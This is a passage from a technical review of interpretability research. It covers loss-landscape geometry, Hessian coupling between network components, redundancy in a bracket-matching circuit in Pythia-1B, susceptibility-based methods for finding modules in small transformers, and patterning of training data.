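Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to relate SGD to the posterior directly. Under Brownian motion, the typical distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time. Late in training, the weights of a network usually spread more slowly. Hennick and De Baerdemacker compare this to water seeping through soil, where dead ends and narrow channels slow the flow, and they model the distance as

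R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ)).

Here λ is the LLC, treated as the fractal dimension of the low-loss region, and the spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly the weights reach new parts of that region. In this model, SGD settles locally into a distorted version of the posterior. Raising the distorted version's probabilities to a power that depends on λ, d_s and a length scale ξ recovers the original. The researcher has to choose ξ.

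The measurements covered several networks, including small language models trained on simple stories. The smallest, with about a million weights, had estimates of λ = 32 and d_s = 21.4, which give an exponent of 0.33. Ten times as much training therefore moved its weights about 2.1 times as far, compared with 3.2 times for Brownian motion. For a fine-tuned ResNet-18 the exponent was only 0.004, so the weights hardly moved. The power law fitted all the models in this comparison well, with r² of at least 0.98.

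These fits are weaker evidence for the theory than they look. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s from the measured exponent and λ, so the relation between the three holds automatically. For the same reason, their prediction that d_s does not exceed λ only requires the exponent to be at most ½. The results show that the weights spread slowly, but not that degeneracy is the reason. In networks trained on handwritten digits, they also found a correlation between the average LLC and the total distance the weights moved, which is more informative because it doesn't rely on d_s.

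In a separate experiment, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons to separate two interlocking crescents of points, using 512 examples and 500 random starting points. They approximated the posterior with SGLD, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared how often SGD and SGLD ended up in each one. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After the correction, with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions were almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009, where zero is a perfect match.

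Part of this agreement comes from the experiment's design. They selected ξ by checking which values made the theory fit the SGD runs. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and LLC, so the comparison could not reveal a probable region that SGD had never found. The result supports a correspondence within the regions that SGD reaches, which is the theory's main subject, but provides little evidence about how probability divides between those regions and the rest of the landscape.

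The correspondence is also less reliable for Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. When Hennick and De Baerdemacker continued training the smallest language model with Adam, the exponent was 0.57, above the predicted maximum of ½. In the networks trained on digits, the LLC correlated strongly with the distance moved under SGD but not under Adam. Hennick and De Baerdemacker suggest that Adam's adjustments change the geometry that the weights move through, in which case the ordinary LLC would not be the right measure of degeneracy under Adam.

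## How weights in different parts of a network interact

Two components of a network are coupled if the effect of changing one depends on how the other is set, no matter how many layers separate them. We can test for this by changing each component alone, changing both together, and comparing the results.

### Measuring an interaction

Suppose we change weight a by s and weight b by t. The interaction of the two changes is the rise in loss when we make both, minus the rises when we make each one alone:

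I(s, t) = L(a + s, b + t) − L(a + s, b) − L(a, b + t) + L(a, b).

A positive interaction means that the two changes together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that they do less. If we expand the loss in powers of s and t, every term that contains only one of them cancels, which leaves

I(s, t) = L_ab st + ½L_aab s²t + ½L_abb st² + ¼L_aabb s²t² + …

Each letter in a subscript stands for one derivative, so L_ab is the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian. If a and b are components instead of single weights, L_ab is a block of the Hessian, with a row for each weight in a and a column for each weight in b.

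For the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², the interaction at a = b = 1 is exactly

I(s, t) = 2st + 2s²t + 2st² + s²t².

When s and t are both 0.1, the interaction is 0.0241, and the Hessian term accounts for 0.02 of it. The approximation fails for ablation, in which researchers disable a component, often by setting its output to zero. Setting either weight to zero makes the network's output zero and raises the loss to 1. Setting both to zero gives the same loss, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, but the Hessian term is +2. Because ablation is a large change, second derivatives at the trained weights can give the wrong sign for its effects.

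The two weights work in series, so removing one makes the other useless. If two parts work in parallel and either can do the whole job, the damage appears only when both are removed, and the interaction is positive.

### A flat direction that comes from coupling

At a = b = 1, all four entries of the Hessian are 2, and its eigenvalues are 4 across the valley and 0 along it. Replacing the off-diagonal entries with zeros turns the valley into a round bowl with a curvature of 2 in every direction. The flat direction therefore exists because the two weights are coupled. Changing either weight alone raises the loss, but a change in the other can offset the increase.

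By contrast, the regression loss (a − 1)² + (b − 2)² is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight. Its off-diagonal Hessian entry is zero, and changes of any size to the two weights don't interact. A separable loss can also have flat directions, but only if some individual weight can change by itself without changing the loss.

Two weights can be coupled without making the Hessian degenerate. For example, the Hessian of the loss (a − 1)² + (b − 1)² + (a − 1)(b − 1) has an off-diagonal entry of 1, but its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so it has no flat direction. At a minimum of any loss with two weights, the absolute value of the off-diagonal entry is at most the geometric mean of the two diagonal entries, and the Hessian has a flat direction exactly when it equals that mean.

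The interaction also depends on how we divide the network into parts. If we describe the two-weight network by the sum and the difference of its weights, the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian at (1, 1) becomes zero, although the valley is the same. Statements about coupling therefore need to specify the parts involved, such as two attention heads.

### Two sources of off-diagonal entries

In a study of methods for tracing predictions back to training examples, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, describe the main source of the block that links components i and j:

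G_ij = average over examples of J_iᵀ H_out J_j.

Here J_i contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights of component i, and H_out contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error, the block is large when the two components move the outputs in similar directions on the same examples. It is zero if the components affect different outputs or affect the outputs on different examples.

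The other source is the network's remaining error, multiplied by the mixed second derivative of its output. In the two-weight network, the off-diagonal entry 4ab − 2 is the sum of an overlap term, 2ab, and an error term, 2(ab − 1). At zero loss the error term is zero, so the entry equals 2 and comes entirely from overlap.

In ReLU networks, the error term links only weights in different layers. Hong and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs w₂ReLU(w₁x). This output is piecewise linear in each weight, so its second derivative with respect to either weight alone is zero wherever it exists, and only the mixed derivative with respect to w₁ and w₂ can be nonzero.

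### Why Hessians look nearly block-diagonal

If we group a network's weights by the neuron they feed into, most of the large entries of the Hessian often fall in square blocks along the diagonal. This means that weights feeding the same neuron interact more strongly than weights feeding different neurons. Collobert reported this pattern in 2004, and *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the first rigorous theory of it.

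The simplest case is a linear classifier with C classes and a separate set of weights for each class. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the diagonal block for class i is the average of p_i(1 − p_i)xxᵀ, where p_i is the probability that the model gives to class i. The block that links classes i and j is the average of −p_i p_j xxᵀ. At random initialization every probability is close to 1/C, so the ratio of their sizes is about

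(1/C²) / [(1/C)(1 − 1/C)] = 1/(C − 1).

The off-diagonal blocks are as large as the diagonal ones with two classes, but only 1% as large with 101 classes. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so the ratio is far below 0.01%. With squared error, the off-diagonal blocks of a linear classifier are exactly zero for any number of classes.

In a network with one hidden layer, the block that links hidden neurons i and j depends on their output weights. For squared error, it is proportional to the sum of v_ci v_cj over all classes c, where v_ci is the weight from neuron i to class c. The diagonal block for neuron i is proportional to the sum of v_ci². Random output weights have random signs, so the products mostly cancel while the squares add up, and the ratio falls as 1/√C. Dong and colleagues prove this rate for both squared error and cross-entropy. For the output layer under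 cross-entropy, the rate is 1/C. (Their theorems compare squared sizes, which gives 1/C and 1/C².)

These proofs apply to Gaussian inputs and freshly initialized weights, in the limit where the number of examples and the input dimension grow together. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with small networks, the within-layer blocks also stayed visible throughout training. They call this effect of the architecture a "static force" and the effect of training a "dynamic force". Under cross-entropy loss, the Hessian of a new network also has a striped pattern of entries between its two layers, which training gradually erases.

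Collobert attributed the block structure to cross-entropy. With two classes, the off-diagonal blocks contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct answer, and this factor shrinks as the network becomes confident. Dong and colleagues point out that the same factor multiplies the diagonal blocks, so it cannot explain why the off-diagonal blocks are smaller. They also found the structure before training, when the network was not yet confident. Collobert saw no such structure with squared error, and Dong and colleagues attribute its absence to the use of only two classes. They don't claim that a large number of classes is the only cause, and the pattern Collobert found with two classes and cross-entropy still needs another explanation.

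### Denser coupling in deeper networks

At initialization, layers that are farther apart tend to interact more. In *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, Zhang (2026) computed the Hessian of a network with four layers of weights, each 500 neurons wide. Blocks between adjacent layers had a striped pattern, with many entries close to zero, while blocks between more distant layers were dense.

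The explanation is simplest in a network without nonlinearities, where the output is a sum over paths and each path contributes the product of its weights. Two weights have a nonzero mixed derivative if some path contains both. A first-layer weight shares a path with a second-layer weight only if both connect to the same neuron between them. With another layer in between, almost any pair of weights shares a path, so nearly all the mixed derivatives can be nonzero.

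Both the stripes and the dense blocks faded during training, leaving a matrix close to block-diagonal. Zhang calculates that, for a network with one hidden layer, the entries between layers shrink in proportion to how far the loss is above its minimum. This calculation covers the error term but omits overlap, which can remain when the loss is zero. In the two-weight network, which has one weight in each layer, the off-diagonal entry at the bottom of the valley is as large as the diagonal entries. The fading therefore occurred in these particular networks but does not follow from low loss in general.

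In transformers, Zhang found one block per head in the query and key matrices, and one per row in most other matrices. According to Zhang, the optimizer Muon works better when it follows this per-head structure and treats each head's query and key weights separately, and the developers of Kimi K3 have adopted a version that does so. Zhang also cites a 2025 experiment in which an optimizer that ignored curvature between layers trained language models almost as well as one that included it. This is good evidence that interactions between layers matter little for the speed of training, but weaker evidence about the effect of disabling two components of a finished model.

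### What small off-diagonal blocks leave open

Off-diagonal blocks of the Hessian can have a large combined effect even when each one is small. In a linear softmax classifier, adding the same vector to the weights of every class raises all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss is exactly flat in that direction. With 1,001 classes, each off-diagonal block is about a thousandth the size of a diagonal block at initialization. But each row contains 1,000 off-diagonal blocks, and their sum exactly cancels the diagonal block. Setting them to zero because they are small would therefore remove the flat direction.

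The size of an off-diagonal entry also depends on the scale of the weights. At (10, 0.1) in the valley ab = 1, the curvature is 0.02 for a and 200 for b, and the off-diagonal entry is 2. That is only 1% of the larger curvature, yet the valley is flat and the two weights can fully compensate for each other. A better measure of coupling is the off-diagonal entry divided by the geometric mean of the two curvatures, which equals 1 everywhere along the valley. This matters most when comparing layers, because their weights can have very different scales.

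Even an off-diagonal entry of exactly zero does not rule out a strong interaction. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, construct a model whose loss, for changes s and t in two components, is

K(s, t) = log cosh s + log cosh t + log cosh(κst).

The Hessian at s = t = 0 is the identity matrix for every value of κ. However, the interaction between two changes of size 1 is log cosh κ, which is 0 for κ = 0 and about 2.3 for κ = 3, and it comes entirely from mixed terms above second order.

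Hong and colleagues noted in 2025 that the evidence for block-diagonal Hessians came from networks with one hidden layer. Zhang's experiments go beyond one hidden layer, but the theorems still don't cover trained networks, because they assume random weights and training can make the output weights of two neurons strongly related.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues studied interactions in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. It has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. The model's developers released 154 checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved during training, so researchers can follow each component from start to finish.

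The model's task was to read a string of nested brackets of up to four types and predict the next closing bracket. At the end of training, its top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

The team first identified the circuit, meaning the components that do this task, by disabling and replacing parts of the network. They made no use of the loss landscape at this stage. The circuit has 26 components and five stages:

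1. Encode each bracket.
2. Update a record of which brackets are open.
3. Read off the type that has to close next.
4. Convert that type into a closing bracket.
5. Adjust the final prediction.

In a test of the second stage, the directions that carry the record were removed from the outputs of five MLPs and three heads. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The circuit is therefore fairly well established, so it can serve as an independent comparison for the geometry.

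### Redundancy among eight attention heads

Disabling components one at a time can miss the role of redundant components. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the function f = a + b − ab at a = b = 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves f at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. If s and t are the changes in a and b, the error is st and the squared error is s²t². The squared error forms two valleys that cross at the trained weights. Changing either weight alone leaves the error at zero, so each weight has an LLC of 0 on its own, but the pair has an LLC of ½.

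All eight heads in layer 0, the model's first layer, belong to the first stage of the circuit. Ji and colleagues measured their importance using the contrast, the model's raw score for the correct closing bracket minus its score for one incorrect closing bracket. If the heads contributed to the contrast independently, disabling all eight would lower it by the sum of the drops from disabling each one alone.

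| Training step | Drop with all eight disabled | Sum of eight single drops | Sum ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 | 0.39 |
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| 27,000 | 2.38 | −0.06 | 0.61 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

*Fall in the contrast after disabling heads in layer 0, from Ji and colleagues*

At step 32,000, disabling all eight heads together removed 79% of the contrast, while the effects of disabling each head alone added up to only 2% of it. This sum is small even when we ignore the signs of the effects, so helpful and harmful heads cancelling out cannot explain the difference. Someone who tested these heads only one at a time at this checkpoint would probably have concluded that the layer's attention hardly mattered.

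Most of this redundancy had disappeared by the end of training, when the single effects added up to 85% of the joint effect. The intact model's contrast was almost the same at both checkpoints (3.55 and 3.54), so how the heads produced the contrast changed much more than the contrast itself. The heads were therefore redundant in the middle of training but only slightly redundant in the finished model.

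The measured effect also depends on the ablation method. In a related test at the final checkpoint, setting the outputs of all eight heads to zero lowered the contrast by 1.78, but replacing each output with its average at that position in the string lowered it by only 0.14. On these strings, the contrast therefore depended mostly on the heads' average outputs and much less on information specific to each string. The large joint effect at step 32,000 may have a similar cause, if later layers still work without one head's average output but not without all eight. That would still be an interaction, but it would not show that the eight heads compute the same thing.

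For bracket matching in ordinary text, zeroing the heads lowered the contrast by 2.28 and averaging them lowered it by 1.69, so the heads' specific information mattered more here. This comparison used only 187 bracket positions.

### Why standard sampling failed

Ji and colleagues asked whether the geometry around the trained weights reflects these roles. An LLC estimate describes the trained model only if the randomly perturbed models used to compute it still make nearly the same predictions. They therefore defined a region in which the KL divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size.

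They then ran the standard sampler with its software library's default settings on five components and the full model, at four checkpoints. All 48 runs ended outside the region. Even at the smaller of two step sizes, the weights typically moved by about three times their original size.

The cause is the noise that the sampler adds at each step. With a step size of η, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of √η, which grows to about √(160η) after 160 steps. For η = 0.00001, that is 0.04, which is large compared with the weights. The pull back towards the trained weights corrects only 0.05% of the displacement per step, too little to matter in 160 steps. The downhill part of each step is much smaller than the noise, but it is consistent, and it fine-tuned the model on the test examples. The average loss then fell below its starting value, so most of the LLC estimates were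 negative.

A stronger pull does not solve the problem. Keeping the weights within 5% of their typical size would take a pull about 7,000 times the default, and at that strength the samples depend almost entirely on the pull and the noise, and hardly at all on the loss. In an earlier sweep with a much weaker pull, the disturbed full model had an average cross-entropy of 10.56, compared with 1.38 for the intact one. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so those samples came from a model that had lost nearly all its abilities.

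This is a serious problem for LLC estimates of large models, unless researchers check how far the weights have moved. It does not undermine the tests on smaller or linear networks whose true coefficients are known.

Ji and colleagues instead disturbed one component at a time by small amounts and discarded any sample that left the region. When they moved the weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, the average rise in KL divergence agreed with the Hessian's prediction to within 0.04%. Within the region, then, the measurements reflect almost nothing except curvature. (For the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions, the Hessian is the Fisher matrix.)

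They also calculated how the LLC estimate would change if the loss were weighted increasingly heavily relative to the pull toward the trained weights. The estimate rose without levelling off, because the curvatures range continuously from large to tiny. This matches Vaintrob's objection that no single coefficient describes a realistic network. The Pythia-1B estimates can still be used to compare components under identical settings, but they are not the exponents that the theory defines.

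### Joint geometry and pairs of components

Coupling should also show up when we disturb several components at once. In a quadratic landscape, the joint LLC estimate for a group is at most the sum of the separate estimates, and coupling lowers it. For the eight heads of layer 0 at the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues measured a joint estimate of 3.90, which is 5.8% below the sum of 4.14.

The gap is in the direction the theory predicts, but its size is a poor measure of how strong the coupling is. If all four entries of the Hessian are 2, and ρ is the weight on the loss divided by the strength of the pull, the joint estimate is 2ρ/(1 + 4ρ) and the two separate estimates add up to 2ρ/(1 + 2ρ). The joint estimate is 2% below that sum when ρ is 0.01 and approaches 50% below it as ρ grows, although the two network weights are perfectly coupled throughout. The settings for Pythia-1B were close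 to the low end of this range, and the estimates were nearly proportional to the sum of the diagonal curvatures, which does not depend on the off-diagonal blocks.

The gap also did not track the redundancy. At step 32,000, when the heads were most redundant under ablation, the gap was only 2.1%, too small to distinguish clearly from sampling error. It was largest at the final checkpoint, when the redundancy had mostly gone. The squared error s²t² suggests one possible reason. Redundancy of that kind does not appear in the Hessian, and it makes the joint LLC larger rather than smaller than the sum of the separate LLCs.

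Ji and colleagues therefore studied pairs of components as well as the Hessian. They scaled each component's output slightly up or down and measured how much scaling one changed the model's response to scaling the other. They then subtracted the part of this joint response that the two separate responses could account for. The squared size of the remainder is the pair's interaction curvature, which is zero if the two scalings affect the model's scores purely additively.

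The researchers tested whether this small-scale measurement rises and falls over training along with the interaction between full ablations. To make the test stricter, they first subtracted the ablation interaction that would occur even if the model's scores responded additively. They studied 43 pairs from the circuit, including 28 among the eight heads of layer 0, and 43 control pairs matched to them by component type and distance between layers.

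For the typical circuit pair, the rank correlation across 148 checkpoints was between 0.44 and 0.56 on three fresh batches of strings. Much of that correlation came from other things that changed during training. After Ji and colleagues controlled for the pair's Fisher matrix, the model's loss and the training step, the correlations fell to 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs.

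The link is weak but consistent. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the remaining variation in ranks, so interaction curvature can't replace joint ablation as a way to find pairs that work together. But the correlation stayed positive when the team left out all pairs involving any one component, and when they resampled the data while preserving the order of the checkpoints. It also remained after they controlled for the off-diagonal entry, which suggests that higher mixed terms carry some information about real interactions. The results on fresh batches rule out an accident of particular strings, but the correlation may not hold in another model or a second training run of this one.

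### How the rest of the network shapes one component's curvature

The curvature for one component also depends on the weights of the others. In the two-weight network, the curvature for a is 2b², so doubling b quadruples it. This is the effect of the mixed term L_aab. To measure something similar in Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from pairs of checkpoints about 6,000 steps apart. They divided the weights into three groups: the component's own weights, the layers before it, and the rest of the network. Each group came from either the earlier or the later checkpoint, giving eight combinations. By comparing all eight, they divided the change in the component's total curvature among the three groups.

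The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change. Earlier layers, which determine the component's input, accounted for 35%, and the rest of the network, mostly later layers, for 44%. Late in training, changes in their input raised the curvature of most components, while changes in their own weights would have lowered it. The hybrids are somewhat artificial, since their parts were never trained together, but the result directly measures coupling across layers. We therefore can't infer from a rise in one component's curvature that the component itself has learned something.

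Comparisons with single ablations support this caution. Changes in a component's total curvature between consecutive checkpoints typically had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating it. But the correlation was almost as high, 0.50, when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own ablation effect with the median effect over all 144 components. Most of the agreement therefore came from trends shared across the whole model.

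A more specific measure is the curvature of the loss as a component's entire output is scaled up or down. It correlated at 0.97 with the component's own ablation effect, but at only 0.12 with the median. This success is less surprising because scaling an output down by a few percent is already a mild form of ablation.

All these results come from one model and one artificial task. On the artificial strings, the LLC estimates at the final checkpoint ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in ordinary text, where the team had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. The gap between the joint and summed estimates for the eight heads of layer 0 also fell below 1% on that text, although disabling all eight still had a large effect.

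## Tracing coupling by changing the data

Ablations and weight perturbations change the network while the data stay fixed. Researchers can also change the data slightly and work out how the low-loss weights respond. If two parts of a network respond to the same change, they may work together.

### One dataset sets the loss everywhere

All points in parameter space share the same examples, so reweighting even one example changes the whole landscape. In the two-weight network, suppose that a share h of the training examples now have a right output of 0 instead of x. The loss becomes

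L^h(a, b) = (1 − h)(ab − 1)² + h a²b².

With h = 0.1, the loss rises from 0 to 0.1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), falls from 1 to 0.9 at the origin, and rises from 64 to 65.7 at (3, 3). The valley floor moves from ab = 1 to ab = 0.9 on both of its disconnected branches.

Replacing a share h of the data with new data changes the loss at each point by hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. In this example, ΔL = 2ab − 1.

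### From a change in the data to a covariance

To measure a response, we need an observable, a number g(w) that we can compute from the weights, such as the loss on one example. Its posterior average is

⟨g⟩_h = N(h) / Z(h),

where N(h) = ∫ g(w) exp(−nβL^h(w)) φ(w) dw and Z(h) is the same integral without g. As before, φ is the prior and β controls the influence of the data. Differentiating the exponential with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβΔL. At h = 0, the quotient rule then gives

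d⟨g⟩/dh = N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z) = −nβ[⟨gΔL⟩ − ⟨g⟩⟨ΔL⟩].

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of g and ΔL under the original posterior. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, define the susceptibility χ as the derivative divided by nβ, so

χ = −Cov(g, ΔL).

If g tends to be high where the new data raise the loss, adding those data lowers the average of g. We can therefore predict this change from random variation under the original data, without retraining the network. Physicists call this relation the fluctuation–dissipation theorem and use it to predict, for example, how a magnet responds to a weak field.

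The formula also covers the competition between distant regions. Let g be 1 in region B and 0 in region A, so that its average is B's probability p. If these are the only two regions, the formula becomes

dp/dh = nβ p(1 − p) × (average ΔL in A − average ΔL in B).

In the earlier example of two basins, each region had a probability of 50% at n = 54,500, with β = 1. If a change in the data raises the loss throughout A by 0.000001, the formula predicts that p rises by 0.0136, which matches the exact answer to four decimal places. If the loss in A rises by 0.0001, the formula predicts an increase of 1.36, which is impossible for a probability, while the true increase is 0.496. A first-order formula can fail badly even when the change in loss looks tiny.

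### Two weights that vary together

Near (1, 1), write a = 1 + u and b = 1 + v. For small changes, the loss (ab − 1)² is approximately (u + v)². With n examples, β = 1 and a Gaussian pull of strength 1 towards the trained weights, the posterior density is then proportional to

exp(−n(u + v)² − ½(u² + v²)).

This distribution is Gaussian, and its covariance matrix is the inverse of the negated Hessian of the exponent. The negated Hessian has 2n + 1 on the diagonal and 2n off it. Inverting it gives each weight a variance of (2n + 1)/(4n + 1) and the pair a covariance of −2n/(4n + 1), so their correlation is −2n/(2n + 1). For n = 100, the correlation is −200/201, or about −0.995.

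Each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.71, but their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.07. The degenerate direction, in which u rises as v falls, appears as a strong negative correlation between the weights. The two weights are in successive layers of the network, but the calculation does not depend on the number of layers between them.

This correlation determines how one weight responds to data that concern only the other. Suppose a is also used for a second task, and new examples of that task add 0.01u to the loss. The average of u falls by 0.501, and the average of v rises by 0.499 to compensate, although the added term does not contain v.

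For a nondegenerate minimum, Elliott and Murfet give a general approximation:

Cov(g, ΔL) ≈ (1/nβ) Σ_i g_i ΔL_i / c_i.

Here c_i is the curvature of the loss in direction i, and g_i and ΔL_i are the slopes of the two functions in that direction. Dividing by the curvature gives the most influence to flat directions along which both functions change. The approximation fails if a direction has no curvature, but we can still estimate the covariance by sampling.

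Weights can be correlated without the losses being correlated. Moving along the valley ab = 1 changes both weights but leaves the network's output the same on every input, so it adds nothing to the covariance between the losses on any two examples. A direction contributes to that covariance only if it changes the losses on both examples, and it can do so even when those changes nearly cancel in the average loss.

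### Responses of examples and of components

If we take the loss ℓ_j on example j as the observable and give more weight to example i, we get the Bayesian influence function. The derivative of the average of ℓ_j with respect to that weight is −β Cov(ℓ_j, ℓ_i), where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. Computing this covariance doesn't require inverting the Hessian. The classical influence function estimates a similar effect but does require the inverse, which doesn't exist when the Hessian has exactly flat directions.

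The loss kernel of Adam and colleagues is the covariance Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j), without the minus sign. It is symmetric, so it describes how strongly two inputs are coupled but not which one influences the other.

A network with weights a, b and c outputs abx for positive inputs and cx for negative ones. The correct output is x. The losses at x = 1 and x = 100 are (ab − 1)² and 10,000(ab − 1)², so their correlation across weight settings is exactly 1. The loss at x = −1 depends only on c, so its covariance with the other two is zero if a and b vary independently of c.

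Two examples can use the same weights even if the covariance of their losses is zero. For example, if one loss varies as w and the other as w², and the distribution of w is symmetric around zero, the losses have zero covariance.

Structural susceptibilities instead measure the response of a component, such as an attention head. The observable is the rise in average loss when only that component's weights move from their trained values. These susceptibilities show which examples the component is sensitive to, whereas the loss kernel compares examples across the whole network.

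The average of this observable is closely related to the component's LLC, but the susceptibility is not the LLC's full rate of change. For a bowl with loss ½w², giving more weight to an example whose own loss is ½cw² produces a susceptibility of −(c − 1)/(2n²β²), which is nonzero unless c is 1. The LLC stays at ½ however steep the bowl becomes. The two differ because the susceptibility keeps the observable fixed while the data change, so it omits the change in the loss being averaged. In this example, that change exactly cancels the response.

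This bowl has no cubic terms, but its response still varies between examples with different curvatures c. It is therefore a counterexample to Elliott and Murfet's argument that patterned responses in a real network are direct evidence of cubic terms in the loss. Such patterns don't show that the landscape is singular, or even that it isn't quadratic.

### From samples to a response matrix

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, turned structural susceptibilities into a procedure for finding groups of components:

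1. Choose the components, for instance every attention head in the network.
2. For each component, run SGLD near the trained weights, moving only that component's weights. Run another chain in which all the weights move.
3. At each sampled setting, record the average loss and the loss on many individual tokens, the pieces of text that the model predicts. Estimate the susceptibility of each component to each token from these records.
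4. Arrange the estimates in a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each component, then standardise each column.
5. Factor the matrix using principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for a few patterns that account for most of the variation.

The formula for a model component's susceptibility contains an unknown constant that depends only on that component. Standardising removes this constant, but also removes information about which model components respond most strongly overall. Each principal component pairs a pattern over tokens with a pattern over heads, so we can ask which text produces a response and which heads share it.

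### Modules in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues applied this to a transformer with three million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLP layers. They trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text, then measured its responses to 20,000 tokens from each of several sources, including computer code, patents and legal opinions.

Earlier work had already identified an induction circuit in this model. After a text has contained "the cat", such a circuit helps the model predict "cat" the next time it sees "the". In this model it consists of two induction heads in layer 1 and three heads in layer 0 that supply them with information. The researchers ran a separate PCA for each layer:

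| Principal component | Variance in layer 0 | Variance in layer 1 | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings against word starts, shared by all heads |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly related to closing brackets |

*Results of Baker and colleagues for a two-layer transformer*

The second component had positive values for all five heads in the known induction circuit and negative values for the other eleven. It also picked out the circuit in three more networks trained from different random seeds. Although it explains little of the variance, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

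The first component may dominate partly because of how the estimate is calculated. One term is the average excess loss on each token when all the weights move, multiplied by a number that depends on the head. This term is therefore the same list of token values for every head, only scaled differently, which would by itself produce a pattern shared by all heads.

The first analysis treated the layers separately, so it shows that heads in both layers respond to similar text but does not directly measure how a layer-0 head interacts with a layer-1 head. A second analysis combined all 16 heads and followed their responses to whole datasets over training. It separated the two induction heads from the other layer-1 heads, but the five circuit heads no longer formed a single group. One layer-0 head stood out in the second component, and another stood out in the third along with the induction heads.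 The analyses therefore support the distinction within layer 1 better than they support the discovery of a complete circuit across layers.

The susceptibilities depend on context. In text from scientific papers, one layer-0 head typically had positive susceptibilities for "to" as an ordinary English word and negative ones for the same token inside a typesetting command. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it works against the prediction. The evidence for this interpretation is weak. Susceptibilities had almost no relationship with each head's direct effect on the model's scores for tokens, and in two heads they checked, negligible correlation with the effects of ablation. They take this to mean that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that ablation does not confirm their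 interpretation.

### Grouping text and images by response

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with about 14 million weights. They found 510 interpretable clusters, including clusters for grammatical patterns, code structure and mathematical notation. In their theory, each susceptibility is a sum over recurring patterns in the data, so tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities.

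Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into patterns that are mostly inactive. Those features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, as Wang and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning*. The match suggests that both methods detect common structure in language, but it can't show that they found the same mechanism inside one network.

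Adam and colleagues first tested the loss kernel on a task with two known parts. They trained a two-layer transformer to do addition and division modulo 97, with separate input symbols for the two operations. Across 10,000 inputs, covariances between addition and division examples clustered tightly around zero, while covariances within each operation were much larger. A map based on the kernel separated the operations and put divisions of zero, which are trivial, in their own small cluster.

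We would expect this if the network used different weights for the two operations. Some weights must differ because the operations use separate input symbols, but Adam and colleagues do not claim to know whether the rest of the computation is also separate.

They then measured correlations between the losses of Inception-v1, an image classifier, on 10,000 images. Animals separated from objects, and dogs, birds and insects formed smaller groups. These groups resembled WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings used to organise the image labels. Some agreement is unsurprising, since the network learned from those labels and related classes often look alike. Neighbours from unrelated classes are more informative. For example, a fluffy fur coat appeared close to fluffy animals, which suggests that the network processes them similarly because of their texture. The groups were absent at the start of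 training. The broad ones appeared early, and the finer ones followed.

### Patterning: choosing data to change a circuit

If susceptibilities predict how internal structure responds to data, we can also use them to choose data that produce a desired response. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Let X be the response matrix, now with a row for each observable and a column for each example, and let dq be a small change in the weights of the examples. The predicted change in the observables is

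dμ = nβX dq.

We choose the target dμ and solve for dq. Usually no exact solution exists or there are many, so Wang and Murfet use the pseudo-inverse of X, which finds the smallest change in the data among those whose effect comes closest to the target. The pseudo-inverse divides by the strength of each response pattern, so it multiplies the estimation error in a pattern of strength 0.01 by 100. Elliott and Murfet recommend damping the weakest patterns.

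Wang and Murfet tested the idea on the induction circuit in the three-million-weight transformer. They scored each training token on the second principal component. They gave tokens with strongly negative scores, many of which completed a repeated phrase, a loss weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, and those in between received intermediate weights. They trained four new models under each condition.

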